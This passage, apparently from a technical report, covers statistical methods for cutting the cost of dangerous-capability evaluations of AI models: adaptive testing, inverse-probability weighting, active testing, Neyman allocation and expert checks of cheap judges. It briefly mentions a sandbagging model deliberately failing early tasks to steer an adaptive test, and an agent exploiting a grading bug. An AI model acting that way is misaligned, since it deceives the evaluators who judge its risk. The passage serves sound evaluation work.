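| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

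Adaptive testing cut the number of questions by at least 80% wherever it reached the target, and by 99.9% on AIR-Bench. The fixed subsets cut it by 80% to 99.8%. They need somewhat more questions but are simpler to use, since the evaluator gives every model the same test and can run all the questions at once.

Random sampling can achieve some of these savings. On HarmBench, a random sample did slightly better than adaptive testing, and on SafetyBench it reached the target with about 556 questions, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after 3,000. On the biology questions, the random sample was only 0.04 behind adaptive testing. The item response model for the biology questions was also fitted to little data. With 10 of the 29 models held out, it estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from only 19 answers.

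A rank correlation of 0.90 among ten models is also compatible with serious mistakes. If a test ranked the most dangerous model fourth and kept the other nine in the right order, the correlation would still be 0.93. A correct ranking can also come from far too few runs to support a claim about safety. Even if the six AIR-Bench questions were a random draw, six safe responses would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 39%.

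### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga tested a simpler rule for agent evaluations, which needs no item response model and keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. If all tasks have the same discrimination, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of solving it. At 30% or 70%, this is still 84% of its maximum, so all the tasks in this band are informative for an agent of typical strength.

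The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On the six with price data, the median saving added up to about \$447 per agent. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the band, too few for a reliable ranking.

An agent's performance also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and chances to retry. Ndzomga therefore held out all agents with a given scaffold and chose the tasks using the rest. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93. In another test, which predicted each agent only from those submitted before it, the average was 0.95. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the most demanding case because 51 agents joined its original 50 over three and a half months, bringing 17 new types of scaffold. The correlation for the later agents was 0.975, but random subsets of the same size did just as well as the filter. The filter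 helped more on other benchmarks, such as CoreBench Hard, where it averaged 0.90 across all of the tests, compared with 0.78 for random subsets.

New scaffolds reduced the accuracy of predicted scores more than that of predicted rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 65% of the variance in scores, down from 90%. This can happen because a new scaffold may shift all scores up or down without changing their order. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability, and recommends a full run after a large jump in capability.

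*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) replaces the agent tasks entirely with cheap single-answer questions, chosen using earlier results to predict scores on four agent benchmarks. With 100 questions, it predicted a held-out model's score to within 4 points on average, at less than 1% of the cost. But the study had only 14 models, and success on short questions is at best indirect evidence that a model can carry out a long attack.

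### When the new model is stronger

Most results so far come from held-out models about as strong as the others, but a new frontier model may be much stronger.

The best-known early method is tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024. It clusters questions by their item response parameters, runs one question from each cluster, and combines a weighted average of the results with the item response model's prediction. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared it with ten other methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 questions per model. For models similar to the earlier ones, tinyBenchmarks had 30% less error than the plain average of a random sample, and adding a regression to a random sample gave 37% less. But when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones, which is when the paper says prediction is most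 needed, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) measured how large the failure can be. They used 30 earlier models to choose a tenth of the questions on seven benchmarks. In the harder test, the earlier models all came from the weaker half and the new models from the top 30%. Their own method picks questions that predict the total score without duplicating each other, then applies a regression. The table shows the typical error in percentage points and the share of model pairs ranked in the right order.

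| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs in order, similar | Pairs in order, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions and regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 92% | 76% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 | 90% | 87% |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 88% | 88% |
| Random sample, corrected prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 88% | 88% |

The method that did best on similar models had three times the error of a plain random sample on stronger models. It also ranked them less accurately, so the stable rankings that Ndzomga found are not guaranteed. The results probably differ because the agents in Ndzomga's data improved gradually. Bowyer and colleagues' method favours questions of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may answer nearly all of them correctly. The regression has no earlier examples of such a result, and it tends to underestimate the best models, which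 is worse than overestimating them when the capability is dangerous.

The method's error seems to depend more on how strong the new model is compared with the earlier ones than on whether it comes from a new family. When Bowyer and colleagues instead held out a whole family of models without restricting the rest to weak ones, the error hardly changed.

The age of the earlier results also matters. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the capabilities of models from early 2026 by having AI judges compare them with older reference models. On science questions, the error nearly doubled when the references came from early 2025 instead of late 2025, and was about 40 times as large with references from 2023. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of newly released models from those of earlier models, and a few scores from the new model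 improved the predictions more than additional old models did.

### Tasks that no earlier model solved

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 security tasks, gave each agent four attempts at every task. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's item response model, which uses the same discrimination for every task, estimates that 66 of the tasks are too difficult for even the strongest agent to solve half the time. Some tasks were not solved by any agent.

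Earlier results can't show how hard a task is if every model failed it. Assuming the task is harder always makes those failures more probable, so the results give a rough lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. Any specific estimate depends on the assumptions built into the software. The task might be slightly too hard for the last generation of models, or it might be impossible because the test environment is broken. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) partly helps by predicting difficulty from features of the task, such as its description and code, but its predictions for the hardest tasks are extrapolated from easier ones.

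Most of the methods above avoid such tasks. Ndzomga's filter removes them by definition, and Spagliardi and colleagues discard questions on which models score almost the same before building their fixed subsets. This makes sense for ranking. When Ndzomga ran only the hardest tasks, the rank correlation fell to 0.64 because nearly all agents failed nearly everything.

Dropping tasks that are too hard for the earlier models is a bad idea if the decision depends on a threshold above those models' abilities. Suppose all tasks have discrimination 2, the chosen ones have difficulty 0, and danger begins at an ability of 3. A model with ability 2 has a 48% chance of solving all 40 chosen tasks, and a model with ability 3 has a 91% chance, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. On ten tasks of difficulty 3, the weaker model would solve about 1 and the stronger model about 5.

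Adaptive testing can reach hard tasks, because a model that keeps succeeding is given harder ones. But it relies on the assumption that a single ability explains success on every task. A model with extra training in one kind of attack might fail ordinary tasks and still solve some that no earlier model could. Its early failures would lead the evaluator to choose easier tasks instead of the ones where it is dangerous. A sandbagging model could cause the same problem by deliberately failing the first few tasks. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harm and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they used several abilities instead of one to describe each model, but they tested how well the method tracks ordinary models during training, which is weak evidence about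 a rare specialist.

The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for tasks that no earlier model solved, and to run them regardless of the results on the other tasks. The evaluator should first check that each reserved task is solvable, for example by having an expert complete it or running a reference solution.

With 60 runs, an evaluator might use 40 on informative tasks and 20 on tasks drawn at random from the unsolved ones. If all 20 fail, the model's average success rate on the unsolved tasks is below 14% with 95% confidence. If one succeeds, it is direct evidence of a capability the earlier models did not show, and the evaluator can repeat the task to see how reliably the model solves it. The evaluator should always run the tasks that experts regard as marking the threshold, and keep them out of the random draw.

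The reserved runs also test the item response model itself. Suppose the 40 informative runs imply that the new model has about a 2% chance of solving each reserved task. It should then solve 0.4 of the 20 on average, and has less than a 1% chance of solving three or more. If it solves that many, the evaluator should stop trusting the predicted score and run more of the hard tasks.

These runs may be the most expensive in the evaluation. Astra's failed three-hour runs cost \$664 on average, and at that rate 20 failures would cost about \$13,300.

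## Sampling with known probabilities to estimate the average

Predictions based on earlier models can be badly wrong when the new model is much stronger. A safer way to use them is to set each task's probability of being sampled, then correct for the uneven probabilities when averaging the results. Poor predictions then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

### Weighting by inverse probability

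Let $y_i$ be 1 if a run of task $i$ shows the dangerous capability and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_i$ be the task's inclusion probability. *Inverse-probability weighting* divides each result by the probability that its task would be in the sample $S$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This estimate is unbiased because each task contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is $y_i$. Over repeated runs $y_i$ averages $p_i$, so the whole estimate averages $\mu$.

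In the invented pool of 1,000 hacking tasks, suppose an evaluator suspects the 100 most dangerous ones and draws 50 of them, plus 50 of the other 900. The inclusion probabilities are 1/2 and 1/18. The sample will contain about 13 successes from the suspicious tasks and 0.5 from the rest, so the plain success rate will average 13.5%. With weights, each success on a suspicious task counts as 2 and each success on another task counts as 18:

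$$\frac{13 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 18}{1000} = 3.5\%.$$

The large weight is also the main source of error. One lucky success among the 900 tasks raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points.

Weights can't correct for tasks that have no chance of selection. If the evaluator never draws the ten tasks with an 80% success rate but still divides by 1,000, the estimate will average 2.7%.

### Choosing each task in light of earlier results

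An evaluator who picks tasks one at a time, using the results so far, usually can't calculate $\pi_i$, because it depends on what the evaluator would have done after other results, including results of tasks that never ran. But the evaluator does know the probability of each draw when making it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) use those probabilities in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* to build the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE. They developed it to correct the training of models on selectively labelled data, but it also works for testing.

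Suppose the evaluator makes $n$ draws without replacement. At draw $m$, the procedure picks task $i_m$, which had probability $q_m$ of being picked from the tasks still left. The evaluator already knows the results of the earlier draws and only has to estimate the total for the remaining tasks. Dividing the new result by $q_m$ does that, so each draw gives its own unbiased estimate of the pool average:

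$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} y_{i_t} + \frac{y_{i_m}}{q_m}\right).$$

LURE is a weighted average of these estimates. Later ones get more weight, in proportion to $1/[(N-m)(N-m+1)]$, because fewer tasks are still unknown. Collecting the terms for each result gives

$$\hat\mu_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\,y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

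There are $N-m+1$ tasks left before draw $m$, so a uniform draw would have $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and a weight of 1. A task that was more likely to be drawn than that gets a weight below 1, and a less likely task gets a weight above 1. If the evaluator runs the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain average.

A pool of three tasks is small enough to check by hand. Task A always succeeds and tasks B and C always fail, so the true average is 0.333. The evaluator draws two different tasks. On the first draw, A has a probability of 0.5 and B and C each have 0.25. For the second draw, the evaluator rescales the probabilities of the two remaining tasks to sum to 1, so if B was drawn first, A has a probability of 2/3.

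| Order of draws | Probability | Plain mean | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| A, C | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| B, A | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C, A | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| B, C | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.417 | 0.333 |

In the first row, the two draws give estimates of $1/(3 \times 0.5) = 0.667$ and $(1+0)/3 = 0.333$. The second has three times the weight of the first, so the combined estimate is 0.417. The plain mean is too high on average because A appears in five samples out of six, compared with two out of three under uniform sampling. LURE removes that bias, and sampling A more often reduces its standard error to 0.15, compared with 0.24 for two uniform draws.

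The probabilities may depend on anything the evaluator has seen so far, but the evaluator must fix $n$ in advance because the weights depend on it. Stopping early because the results look reassuring would reintroduce the bias.

A method that always picks a particular task next, such as greedy coverage selection, gives every other task zero probability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest following the method most of the time and drawing uniformly at random with a small probability. This makes the estimate unbiased but can be wasteful. With 100 draws from 1,000 tasks and a 10% chance of a uniform draw, the method's preferred task gets a weight of about 0.1 on the first draw, and any other task gets about 9.1. Most of the information about the average then comes from the few uniform draws. Spreading the probability more smoothly over the tasks works better.

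### Active testing

LURE corrects for the probabilities but doesn't determine what they should be. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, get them from a *surrogate model*, a cheaper model whose predictions guide the choice of cases. The evaluator

1. has the surrogate predict the result of every task that has not run,
2. draws a task with a probability based on its prediction,
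3. runs and grades it,
4. updates the surrogate if that is affordable, and repeats until the budget runs out.

LURE gives the final estimate. For a capability test, the surrogate could be an item response model or a small language model that predicts which tasks the new model will solve.

Kossen and colleagues recommend drawing tasks in proportion to their expected loss, which here is their predicted success rate. If every task has a fixed outcome and the predictions are perfect, a single draw gives the exact average, because the evaluator always draws a success and its weight equals $\mu$.

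Agent runs are less predictable, and this changes the best probabilities. For a single draw, the variance of the weighted result is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mu^2 .$$

Setting $q_i$ proportional to $p_i$ gives a single-draw variance of $\mu - \mu^2$, the same as uniform sampling, so an evaluator who knew every success rate and sampled in proportion to it would gain no precision. The variance is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, which cuts it by 46% in the invented pool.

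On image classification, where outcomes are close to fixed, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two of the simpler image collections, and about half as many on a harder one. But the results depended heavily on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used a standard neural network's own uncertainty to choose its test images, the error was larger than with random sampling, because that uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistakes the network makes confidently. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that experiment because it made different mistakes from the network. Using a new model's predecessor as the surrogate could cause the same problem, since the two may make the same mistakes.

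Setting a minimum probability for every task also helps. Without one, a task could get such a low probability from the surrogate that its weight is in the thousands, and a single unexpected result would outweigh all the others. A floor of one tenth of the uniform probability keeps the weights below about ten.

### Averaging the predictions instead

If the surrogate is good, it's tempting to skip the weights and average its predictions. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, do this. They use the test results only to improve the surrogate, and estimate the average as

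$$\hat\mu_{\text{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the surrogate's final prediction for task $i$. The evaluator can choose tasks in any way, without keeping track of probabilities, and each update revises the predictions for the whole pool. In LURE, by contrast, a bad weight from an early draw stays in the estimate for good.

On three image collections, the active surrogate estimate beat LURE without using any test labels, while LURE used up to 50. The surrogate had been trained on 40,000 labelled images, which was enough for it to predict the other network's error rate.

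When we average a surrogate's predictions, any errors in them go straight into the estimate. Suppose a surrogate is right about 990 tasks in the invented pool but gives the ten most dangerous ones a success rate of 1% instead of 80%. The average of its predictions is 2.7%, and it stays there until running one of those ten tasks, or a similar enough one, corrects the surrogate. LURE with the same surrogate would draw those tasks too rarely but give them a large weight when it drew them. Its estimates would scatter more, but their average would still be the correct 3.5%. Using an item response model to fill in results for tasks that weren't run carries the same risk of bias as averaging a surrogate's predictions.

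Kossen and colleagues broke their estimator's error into parts in an experiment where the surrogate's initial training data contained no examples of the digit seven. Nearly all of the error came from imperfect training of the surrogate, and only 0.00013% from the limited size of the pool. When they kept updating the surrogate with test results, it learned about sevens and the estimate was more accurate than LURE's. Without updates, both methods did poorly. An evaluator faces a similar problem when a new frontier model can do things its predecessors couldn't, but has far fewer results to learn from.

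Published comparisons can hide this kind of bias because they usually report only the squared error, which adds squared bias to variance. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, give an example with a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. With 60 to 100 labels, an active-testing method consistently overestimated the accuracy. Its typical error hardly changed as labels were added, because the falling variance offset the growing bias. Anyone with complete results for an older model can check for this bias by repeating the sampling procedure many times on those results and comparing the average estimate with the true value.

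### Active testing on language models

Updating a surrogate after every result takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that a method requiring much less compute can work. They put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update it afterwards.

They tested Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The models had to classify the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, separate subjective from objective sentences, detect hate speech, and answer MMLU questions. They estimated each model's average logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

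Across the four tasks other than MMLU, the median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, about the same improvement as random sampling would get from 47% more labels. Reductions of 25% to 50% were typical, and the largest was about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter Llama was good enough to choose test cases for the 70-billion-parameter one. On one Llama configuration, the method also worked when the evaluator ran the target model only on the chosen cases, which matters for agent tests because running the target is the main expense.

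MMLU was harder, and weak surrogates worked poorly on it. Berrada and colleagues describe these failures as graceful, with errors close to those of random sampling. That description is slightly too favorable for the small Llama. When it was used to select questions for the large Llama, the squared error was 15% to 40% higher than with random sampling.

The worst failure was on film reviews. With the large Llama as both surrogate and target, the squared error after 400 labels was more than three times that of random sampling. The cause was wrong labels in the data. Of 45 reviews on which the target was most confidently "wrong", 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate was also confident about these reviews, so it gave them a low probability of being sampled. Whenever one was sampled, its huge loss was multiplied by a large weight. Either removing the suspicious reviews or using the smaller surrogate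 solved the problem.

In a capability test, a faulty judge could do the same damage. If the agent exploits a grading bug to get credit for a task that the surrogate predicted was nearly impossible, that one result can dominate the estimate. An expert should therefore check the results with large weights first, by hand.

An evaluator who does this only once also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues used a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples at random from the weighted results and measures how much their averages vary. They used it to estimate LURE's squared error and to put a 95% interval around that estimate. The intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most cases once there were at least 100 labels. The 88% doesn't show how often an interval around the average rate would contain the true rate, because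 these intervals are only for the squared error.

Many agent evaluations have fewer than 100 runs, which is where the bootstrap was least reliable. It also fails for rare behaviour, because if no run in the sample shows the behaviour, every bootstrap sample averages zero and the estimated error is also zero.

### Setting the number of runs for each group

A model can classify a sentence with one word, but most dangerous tasks require long answers or many actions. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE to written answers and found that it did worse than uniform sampling on all four of their benchmarks.

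Liu, Liu and colleagues first measured the surrogate's uncertainty about each word it wrote. This mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the phrasing, since a model may consistently give the same answer in many different wordings. Language models are also often overconfident, so the measure differs little between easy and hard questions. They then tried *semantic entropy*, which groups the surrogate's answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups, but LURE still performed worse. They attribute this to the weights on individual questions. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the target, the question gets a low probability of being sampled, and therefore a large weight if it is sampled. Such disagreements between the two models were common.

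Their solution is to sort the tasks into strata by predicted difficulty and draw uniformly within each stratum. All tasks in a stratum then have the same weight, so one bad prediction can't produce an extreme weight. As with clusters of similar texts, the estimate is unbiased even if the sorting is poor.

The remaining question is how many runs each stratum should get. Let stratum $h$ have $N_h$ tasks, $n_h$ runs and an average result of $\bar y_h$, and let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation of single results within it. The estimate and its approximate variance are

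$$\hat\mu = \sum_{h}\frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \sum_{h}\frac{N_h^2}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

One more run in stratum $h$ reduces the variance by about $N_h^2\sigma_h^2/(N^2 n_h^2)$. If this were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a run there would improve the estimate. At the best allocation it must therefore be equal everywhere, which means that $N_h\sigma_h/n_h$ is the same for every stratum. With $n$ runs in total,

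$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k}.$$

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Large strata get more runs, and so do strata with unpredictable results.

In the invented pool, a perfect surrogate would sort the tasks into their three true groups. A single run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.1 for the 1% tasks and 0.4 for both the 20% and the 80% tasks. The products $N_h\sigma_h$ are 89.5, 36 and 4, and splitting 100 runs in proportion to them gives the groups 69, 28 and 3 runs. This lowers the standard error from the 1.8 points of a simple random sample to 1.3. A simple random sample would need about 200 runs to match that, and the extra 100 runs would cost about \$40,000 at \$397 each.

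The next table compares this with other ways to use the 100 runs. Proportional allocation gives each group runs in proportion to its size. The last two rows use Neyman allocation with a surrogate that puts some tasks in the wrong group.

| Design | Runs on 1%, 20% and 80% tasks | Standard error | Chance of no success on the 80% tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 90, 9, 1 on average | 1.8 points | 43% |
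| Proportional allocation | 90, 9, 1 | 1.6 points | 20% |
| Neyman allocation | 69, 28, 3 | 1.3 points | 0.8% |
| Ten 80% tasks sorted with the 1% tasks | 71, 28, 1 on average | 1.6 points | 52% |
| All 100 risky tasks swapped with harmless ones | 92, 7, 1 on average | 2.1 points | 53% |

In the fourth row, the surrogate wrongly predicts that the model can hardly ever solve the ten most dangerous tasks. The estimate of the average is still unbiased and slightly more precise than with a simple random sample, but the chance of seeing no success on those ten tasks is 52%, compared with 43%. So a sampling method can improve the estimate of the average while making the evaluator more likely to miss the worst cases. In the last row, the surrogate predicts high risk where the risk is low and low risk where it is high, and even the estimate of the average is worse than with a simple random sample.

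Nobody knows $\sigma_h$ before testing, so Liu, Liu and colleagues approximate it. They run the surrogate ten times on each question and put the questions on which it always gives the same answer into one stratum. They divide the rest into four equal strata by semantic entropy. If $s_h$ is the average share of runs that give the surrogate's most common answer, the allocation is

$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)} + 0.75\right).$$

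The added 0.75 reduces the possible gain but protects against a misleading surrogate. Because the square root is never more than 0.5, the sampling rate in one stratum can't exceed the rate in another by more than two thirds. With the true success rates in place of $s_h$, the strata in the invented pool would get 87, 12 and 1 runs, and the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

They tested the method on three sets of exam-style questions and one set of questions about images, with models up to GPT-5.4. It reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it needed 22 labels to match the precision of 30 uniformly sampled ones. On one benchmark, proportional allocation lowered the squared error by 8.6% compared with uniform sampling, and the method's own allocation lowered it by 16.3%.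 Using the true standard deviations would have lowered it by 17.2%, so a better surrogate could have added very little with those strata.

These savings are smaller than in the invented pool, where the surrogate sorts the tasks perfectly and the model being tested almost never succeeds at most of them. The questions also had answers that a program could check. Liu, Liu and colleagues say that open-ended answers remain difficult, because errors in grading can hide errors in the estimate.

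### Cheap judges and expert judges

Inverse-probability weighting can also decide which results an expert should grade. Suppose a cheap AI judge grades every run and an expert checks a random share $\pi$ of them. Let $G$ be the cheap judge's verdict on a run and $H$ the expert's, each 1 for a dangerous success and 0 otherwise, and let $\xi$ be 1 if the expert checks the run and 0 if not. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, average the quantity

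$$G + \frac{\xi}{\pi}\,(H-G)$$

over all runs. The expert's corrections count $1/\pi$ times as much to make up for the runs without a check. The result is an unbiased estimate of what the expert would have found by grading everything, even if the cheap judge is consistently wrong in one direction.

How much should the expert check? Let $V$ be the variance of the expert's verdicts and $D$ the share of runs on which the two judges disagree. The variance per run is $V - D + D/\pi$. If a run with its cheap grade costs $c_0$ and an expert check costs $c_H$, the average cost per run is $c_0 + \pi c_H$. For a given budget, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the product of the two, which is smallest at

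$$\pi^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_H}\cdot\frac{D}{V-D}}.$$

If this is more than 1, or if $D$ is at least as large as $V$, the expert should grade every run. Angelopoulos and colleagues count only the cost of grading in $c_0$, but for agents $c_0$ should also include the cost of the run, which changes the answer a lot.

The more each run costs, the larger the share of runs an expert should check. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, the judges disagree on 5% of runs and an expert check costs \$100. If a run and its cheap grade together cost \$1, the expert should check 5.6% of the runs. At \$51, the share rises to 40%. At \$398, roughly the cost of one of Astra's long runs plus a dollar for grading, the expert should check all of them.

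*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for a judge about 16 times cheaper than the expensive one. Under this rule, the best share of expensive labels was about 17%, but the study used 5%. For several judges at different prices, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how to combine them, shifting towards the more accurate ones as the budget grows.

Random checks work poorly when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the cheap judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. The cheap judge and the expert then disagree on 5.1% of runs ($D = 0.051$), while the variance of the expert's verdicts is only $V = 0.0196$. Since $D$ is larger than $V$, the cheap judge doesn't help if the expert checks runs at random.

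The judge becomes useful again if the expert concentrates on the runs where it is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of checking a run is proportional to the square root of the expected squared disagreement between judge and expert on that run, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the judge flags 67 of 1,000 runs, of which 18 are real successes, and misses 2 successes among the other 933. Suppose the expert checks all 67 flagged runs and a random tenth of the others, about 160 in total. The estimate will be 1.8% if the checks find neither missed success, and each one they find adds 1 percentage point. The standard error for the success rate on these 1,000 runs is 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 if the expert checks 160 runs at random.

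Checking only the flagged runs would save 93 checks, but it wouldn't measure how many successes the judge misses. If the judge caught only half of the real successes, the estimate would be 1% instead of 2%, and the expert's results wouldn't reveal the error.

In experiments, targeting the checks has helped less than in this example. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often an expensive AI judge would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, and reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed for expensive grading alone. The cheap judge was a smaller AI model, and the settings came from comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when the researchers had to learn the settings from the first 200 results. On ordinary sets of questions, choosing which answers to check was only slightly better than checking a fixed share at random, because the cheap judge's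 stated uncertainty did not predict its mistakes well.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much of this complexity is worthwhile. They took collections of answers that people had already graded and simulated choosing which answers people should grade. Their reference method sorts the answers into ten groups by the automatic judge's score, draws from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human grades, weighted by group size. Using the scores again to correct the estimate, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do, reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because sorting had already captured most of the information in the scores.

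Unequal allocation sometimes gained more, but it could also increase the error when the cheap judge gave confident scores to a group of answers whose human grades varied, so that the group got too few checks. Collecting some grades first to learn the allocation had mixed results. On a test of whether 19 systems supported their answers with evidence, a cautious version of this approach beat an allocation based on scores alone for 17 systems. On data about people's preferences, it did so in only one of eight settings. The usual 95% intervals in the evidence test contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

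Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional allocation, but there is a good case for departing from it when the dangerous behaviour is rare. In the example with 67 flagged runs, proportional allocation would send only 11 of them to the expert and give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 0.4. The evaluator should still have the expert check a substantial random sample of the runs that the judge did not flag, because those checks are the only direct evidence of what the judge misses. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment.

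## Bayesian design: choosing the next run from the results so far

Unlike weighted sampling, *Bayesian design* does not require every task to have some chance of selection. The evaluator states in advance how plausible each success rate is, works out which run would reduce the remaining uncertainty most, runs it, updates those plausibilities and repeats. This can save many runs, but the result depends on the initial assumptions.

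### Beliefs about a single task

A *prior* is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before testing, and the *posterior* is what it becomes once the evaluator has taken the results into account. For an elicitation probability, the usual prior is a *Beta distribution*, which has two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both are 1, the prior is flat and every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. Suppose task $i$ then succeeds in $r_i$ of $n_i$ runs. The posterior is

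$$p_i \mid r_i \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(\alpha + r_i,\; \beta + n_i - r_i),$$

so updating only takes counting. Four failed runs turn a flat prior into Beta(1, 5), which has a mean of 17%. One success and three failures would give Beta(2, 4), with a mean of 33%.

Kher and colleagues give each prompt its own posterior and combine these into three summaries of the whole pool. For the average rate and the worst-case rate, a computer draws a random rate for every prompt from its posterior, records the average or the most dangerous value, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the recorded values measures the uncertainty. The number of prompts above a threshold $\tau$ needs no simulation. If $g_i$ is the posterior probability that $p_i$ exceeds $\tau$, then

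$$E[C_\tau] = \sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{Var}(C_\tau) = \sum_i g_i(1-g_i).$$

A prompt adds the most to this variance when $g_i$ is 50%, and almost nothing when the evaluator is nearly sure which side of the threshold the prompt is on.

### Scoring the possible runs

The evaluator then works in a loop:

1. update the posterior with the latest result,
2. score each possible run by how much it should reduce the uncertainty,
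3. run and grade the task with the highest score,
4. stop once the estimate reaches a stated precision or the budget runs out.

Kher and colleagues measure uncertainty by the variance of the threshold count. A run of task $i$ changes only that task's term, so its score is

$$g_i(1-g_i) - E\big[g_i'(1-g_i')\big],$$

where $g_i'$ is the probability after the run. The evaluator doesn't know yet how the run will end, so the expectation averages over success and failure.

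Suppose the question is whether a task's rate exceeds 50%. For an untried task with a flat prior, $g_i$ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A success would raise $g_i$ to 0.75 and a failure would lower it to 0.25. Either result would reduce the variance to 0.1875, so the run's score is 0.0625.

A task that has failed in all four of its runs has a $g_i$ of only 1/32 and a variance of 0.0303. Another failure, which has a posterior probability of 5/6, would reduce the variance to 0.0154, and a success would increase it to 0.0974. The expected variance after another run is 0.0291, so the score is 0.0012. The untried task scores 51 times as high, so the loop will not run the failed task again for a long time.

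That makes sense for the question asked, since a model with an 80% success rate on a task would fail four times in a row only 0.16% of the time. But with a 5% success rate, it would do so 81% of the time, so four failures are only weak evidence against a rate of 5%. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 5% instead, the order of the scores reverses.

| Results so far | Score, threshold of 50% | Score, threshold of 5% |
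|---|---|---|
| No runs | 0.0625 | 0.0023 |
| 2 successes in 4 runs | 0.0244 | under 0.0001 |
| 0 successes in 4 runs | 0.0012 | 0.0075 |

The threshold therefore determines which risks the evaluator stops examining. With a threshold of 50%, the evaluator stops examining tasks the model completes one time in twenty, even though an attacker who tries such a task 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

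Kher and colleagues test two versions of the loop. The *greedy* version calculates the chance of success from the posterior mean, as in the example. *Thompson sampling* draws a random rate from each posterior and calculates the scores as if those rates were true. This makes the choice of tasks more varied and can also help in a search for failures. Greedy selection was slightly more efficient for estimating the threshold count.

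### Four case studies

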